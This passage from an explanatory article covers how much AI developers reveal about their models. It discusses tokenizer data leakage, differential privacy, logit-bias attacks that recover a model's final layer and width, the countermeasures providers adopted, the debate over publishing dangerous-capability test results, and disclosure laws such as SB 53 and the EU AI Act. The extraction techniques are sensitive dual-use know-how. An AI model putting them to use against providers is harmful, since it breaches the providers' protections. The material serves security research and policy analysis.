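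Randomised merges might still help conceal how much of the data is code or in each language. Hayase and colleagues' estimates of those shares rely on merge order, so randomness could make them less accurate, but the new study didn't test this. A developer worried about one sensitive collection could more simply leave it out of the text used to build the tokenizer. The model can still learn from the collection, but the tokenizer then contains no direct trace of it and encodes it slightly less compactly.

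### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is the best-known method of publishing statistics with a mathematical guarantee. The publisher adds random noise in such a way that including or excluding any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a method M has to satisfy

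P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The formula limits a likelihood ratio, so whatever the publisher releases can be at most e^ε times as probable with the record as without it. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.11, so a reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that someone's record was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent.

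This limit holds regardless of what else the reader knows, so it addresses the mosaic effect for individual records. The ε values of several releases add up. Ten releases at 0.1 each total 1, which raises the limit on the ratio to 2.7.

By the same arithmetic, the guarantee is weak for large groups of records. If a website contributes 100 pages and each page is one record, the limit for the whole site is e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which gives no practical protection. To protect whole sites, a developer has to treat each site as one record, limit its contribution and add enough noise to mask that contribution. Jain and colleagues tested limiting contributions but not building a tokenizer from noisy counts.

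The guarantee also doesn't hide facts about the data as a whole, and its inventors didn't intend it to. Suppose a million documents include 300,000 files of code, and a developer publishes that count with differential privacy at an ε of 0.1. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 10. A reader can't tell whether any particular file was included, but still learns that code makes up 30 percent of the documents, to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. In Dwork's usual example, a study that shows smoking causes cancer may lead an insurer to charge a smoker more, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record, so it has not breached the guarantee.

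A model's ability is a global property because it usually depends on a great many documents and on the training method. Removing one document rarely changes it, so a method that hides each document can leave the ability fully visible. A developer could instead require that its publications be almost equally probable whether or not the model has the ability. At an ε of 0.1, a reader who initially gave the ability a 10 percent probability could raise that to at most 10.9 percent. But customers and auditors would also learn almost nothing about the ability from such a model card, and the guarantee would not cover the price, the release date or anything else outside the card.

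### How providers changed their interfaces

The 2024 measurements of model width relied on two functions that providers offered together. One returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, usually as logarithms. The other, logit bias, let customers add a number to a token's score to make it more or less likely. Researchers could collect the scores of the whole vocabulary by using the bias to raise a few tokens at a time into the list of most likely ones.

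Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google made it harder to use the two functions together after a 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the method never worked on its models.

On OpenAI's service, a bias still affected which token the model chose, but no longer changed the probabilities that customers received. Some customers found out when their programs stopped working as expected. One had been using GPT-4 for multiple-choice questions and wanted the probability of each letter from A to E. Biasing all five letters had put them in the list of the five most likely tokens. After the change, the model still answered with a single letter, B, but the list showed words such as "The" and "Option" instead of the other letters. In the forum thread *Logit_bias not working as expected*, another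 user explained that researchers had used the old behaviour to work out model parameters. A customer in a second thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, had the same problem and asked for a workaround.

Carlini and colleagues discuss other possible changes, nearly all of which take something away from customers.

| Change | Cost | Effect on measuring width |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Customers can't steer the choice of words | Prevents the known methods |
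| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Customers can block words but not favour them | Prevents the known methods |
| Allow biases or probabilities, but not both | Customers can't get probabilities for a restricted choice | Makes it at least ten times as expensive |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | The provider has to track all users' requests together, which threatens their privacy | Works only if outsiders can't get around the limit |
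| Add noise to the scores | The model becomes less useful | Depends on the amount of noise |
| Pad the final layer with false dimensions | Very little | Gives a false width |

In the last of these, the provider falsifies the model's width by adding extra columns to the table of weights in the final layer and feeding them random numbers. The numbers are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably but large enough to look real. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. An outsider who measured only the width would overestimate the model's size, but the model's factual recall would stay the same and could expose the mismatch.

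Google's and OpenAI's changes made measuring width more expensive but not impossible. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that collecting enough outputs to map the final layer of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $500 with access to biased probabilities and about $16,000 without any probabilities. They noted that someone who had paid for this once could publish the result, letting anyone recover further outputs much more cheaply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to recover a token's probability under OpenAI's new rules by finding the smallest bias that makes the model choose it.

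A service that hides token probabilities can still reveal part of a model's weights if it lists tokens in order of probability. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) studied such services in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. A model's limited width rules out most orders. In their small example, with seven tokens and a width of three, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. Which orders can occur depends on the final layer, so complete rankings reveal that layer approximately. A shorter list prevents this and, if it is long enough, still lets customers verify which model they are using. For Olmo 3 8B, an open model, a ranking had to include the top 2,481 tokens before the model's post-trained version could be ruled out as its source.

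Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, went further and assumed a service that accepts biases but returns only the chosen token. Researchers already knew that such a service reveals the differences between scores. In tests on open models, Chen and Gong found that rounding errors can also reveal the scores themselves. Reordering the arithmetic suppressed this second leak without changing the model's choices in their tests, so the fix had almost no downside for customers, but it doesn't stop the differences between scores from leaking.

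All these measures protect the design of the final layer, which is only weakly related to what a model can do. Someone can still test a model's mathematical ability by giving it problems through the same interface. Hiding probabilities could matter more for an ability that the developer has trained the model not to show, because the probabilities may reveal that the model was close to answering when it refused.

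### The dispute over publishing test results

Results of dangerous-capability tests reveal a capability more directly than a model's width does, so the case for withholding them is stronger. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) make that case most fully in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers from universities and policy institutes.

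They argue that a published result can show that a new kind of attack is possible and so encourage others to invest in it. They cite a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. The test questions are hazardous too, because someone could train another model on them. So are elicitation techniques, which may draw out the same ability in a similar model. A company that learns from published results that it is behind may also rush its own release and spend less time on safety.

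They suggest that, before release, developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and set those thresholds high enough to avoid sharing details. Developers would share more once the model is released. They would promptly report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to its abilities.

Coarse reporting of this kind protects the details but still reveals that something is possible, which was the valuable information in the nuclear example. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, other laboratories learned that a model could reach that level, without seeing any test questions. High thresholds also leave a wide range of capability below them, so a reader told only that a model has not passed one can't tell whether it came close.

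One argument for publishing metadata is that secrecy could hurt honest readers more than determined adversaries. Auditors need to know what the developer tested, buyers have to decide whether a model is safe to install, and governments have to prepare for attacks that the model makes easier. These readers would lose the information, while states and large competitors could still pay for size estimates, run their own tests on released models and recruit former employees. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar argument about interfaces, noting that the outputs that reveal a model's width also let customers detect unannounced changes. If the outputs change but still fit the same final layer, for example, the provider has probably altered the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of it. Finlayson and colleagues judge that this benefit outweighs the harm, since knowing the width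 doesn't help a competitor build a better model.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that the full set of token probabilities a model produces at a single step lies on a geometric surface unique to that model. Outsiders can't practically reconstruct this surface for a large model. This could be useful to regulators, because a provider could share the surface with a trusted auditor, who could then check which model produced a disputed output without seeing the rest of the weights.

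Supporters of withholding can reply that auditors and governments don't need public documents, because developers can show them the results in confidence. Shevlane and colleagues recommend sharing risk assessments before release with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public. Supporters can also argue that making a dangerous skill harder to elicit matters even if it doesn't stop everyone. A state may be able to work out how to elicit it, but an ordinary criminal may not, and there are more criminals than hostile states.

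Supporters of publishing can answer that developers can refuse confidential access unless a law requires it, and that most buyers will never get it. Public claims also attract critics the developer would not have chosen. For instance, Sturgeon and Chan found the errors in the first estimates of closed models' sizes because the code was public.

Neither side has measured how much harm publication causes or prevents. Whether withholding a fact is worthwhile probably depends on the type of fact. Outsiders can't easily find a proxy for an elicitation technique or a set of hazardous test questions, so withholding these protects the capability, and most customers can manage without them. Withholding parameter counts and training compute protects less, because determined outsiders can often estimate them and they reveal little about any one dangerous skill. It also deprives honest readers of information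 they can use in many ways. Test scores lie in between, since they help criminals choose a model but also help buyers decide how much protection to demand.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

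SB 53 in effect lets developers remove or blur details but restricts falsifying them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

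The rule about describing redactions makes gaps more informative. A note that a developer removed biology results for public safety suggests that those results were sensitive, unless the developer redacts the same section for every model. Complying with the law can also reveal facts it doesn't require developers to publish. A developer that calls a release a frontier model under SB 53 implies that its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, though a cautious company might use the label for a smaller model.

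The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish a safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" to protect public safety, trade secrets and personal privacy, among other things. The state's attorney general could see a copy with far fewer redactions. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's law.

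The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template has only three ranges for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Most frontier models probably belong in the top range, so the answer hardly distinguishes them. The template reveals more about sources. Large developers must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they collected text from, measured by the amount of content, so readers can identify those domains without examining a tokenizer.

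Developers give the more sensitive documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. It includes the model's architecture, parameter count and training compute. For models that pose systemic risk, it also includes a detailed account of the evaluations and their results. Officials must keep trade secrets in it confidential. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version. Developers that have signed the voluntary code of practice agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Independent researchers and most customers therefore still have to estimate a model's size and test results.
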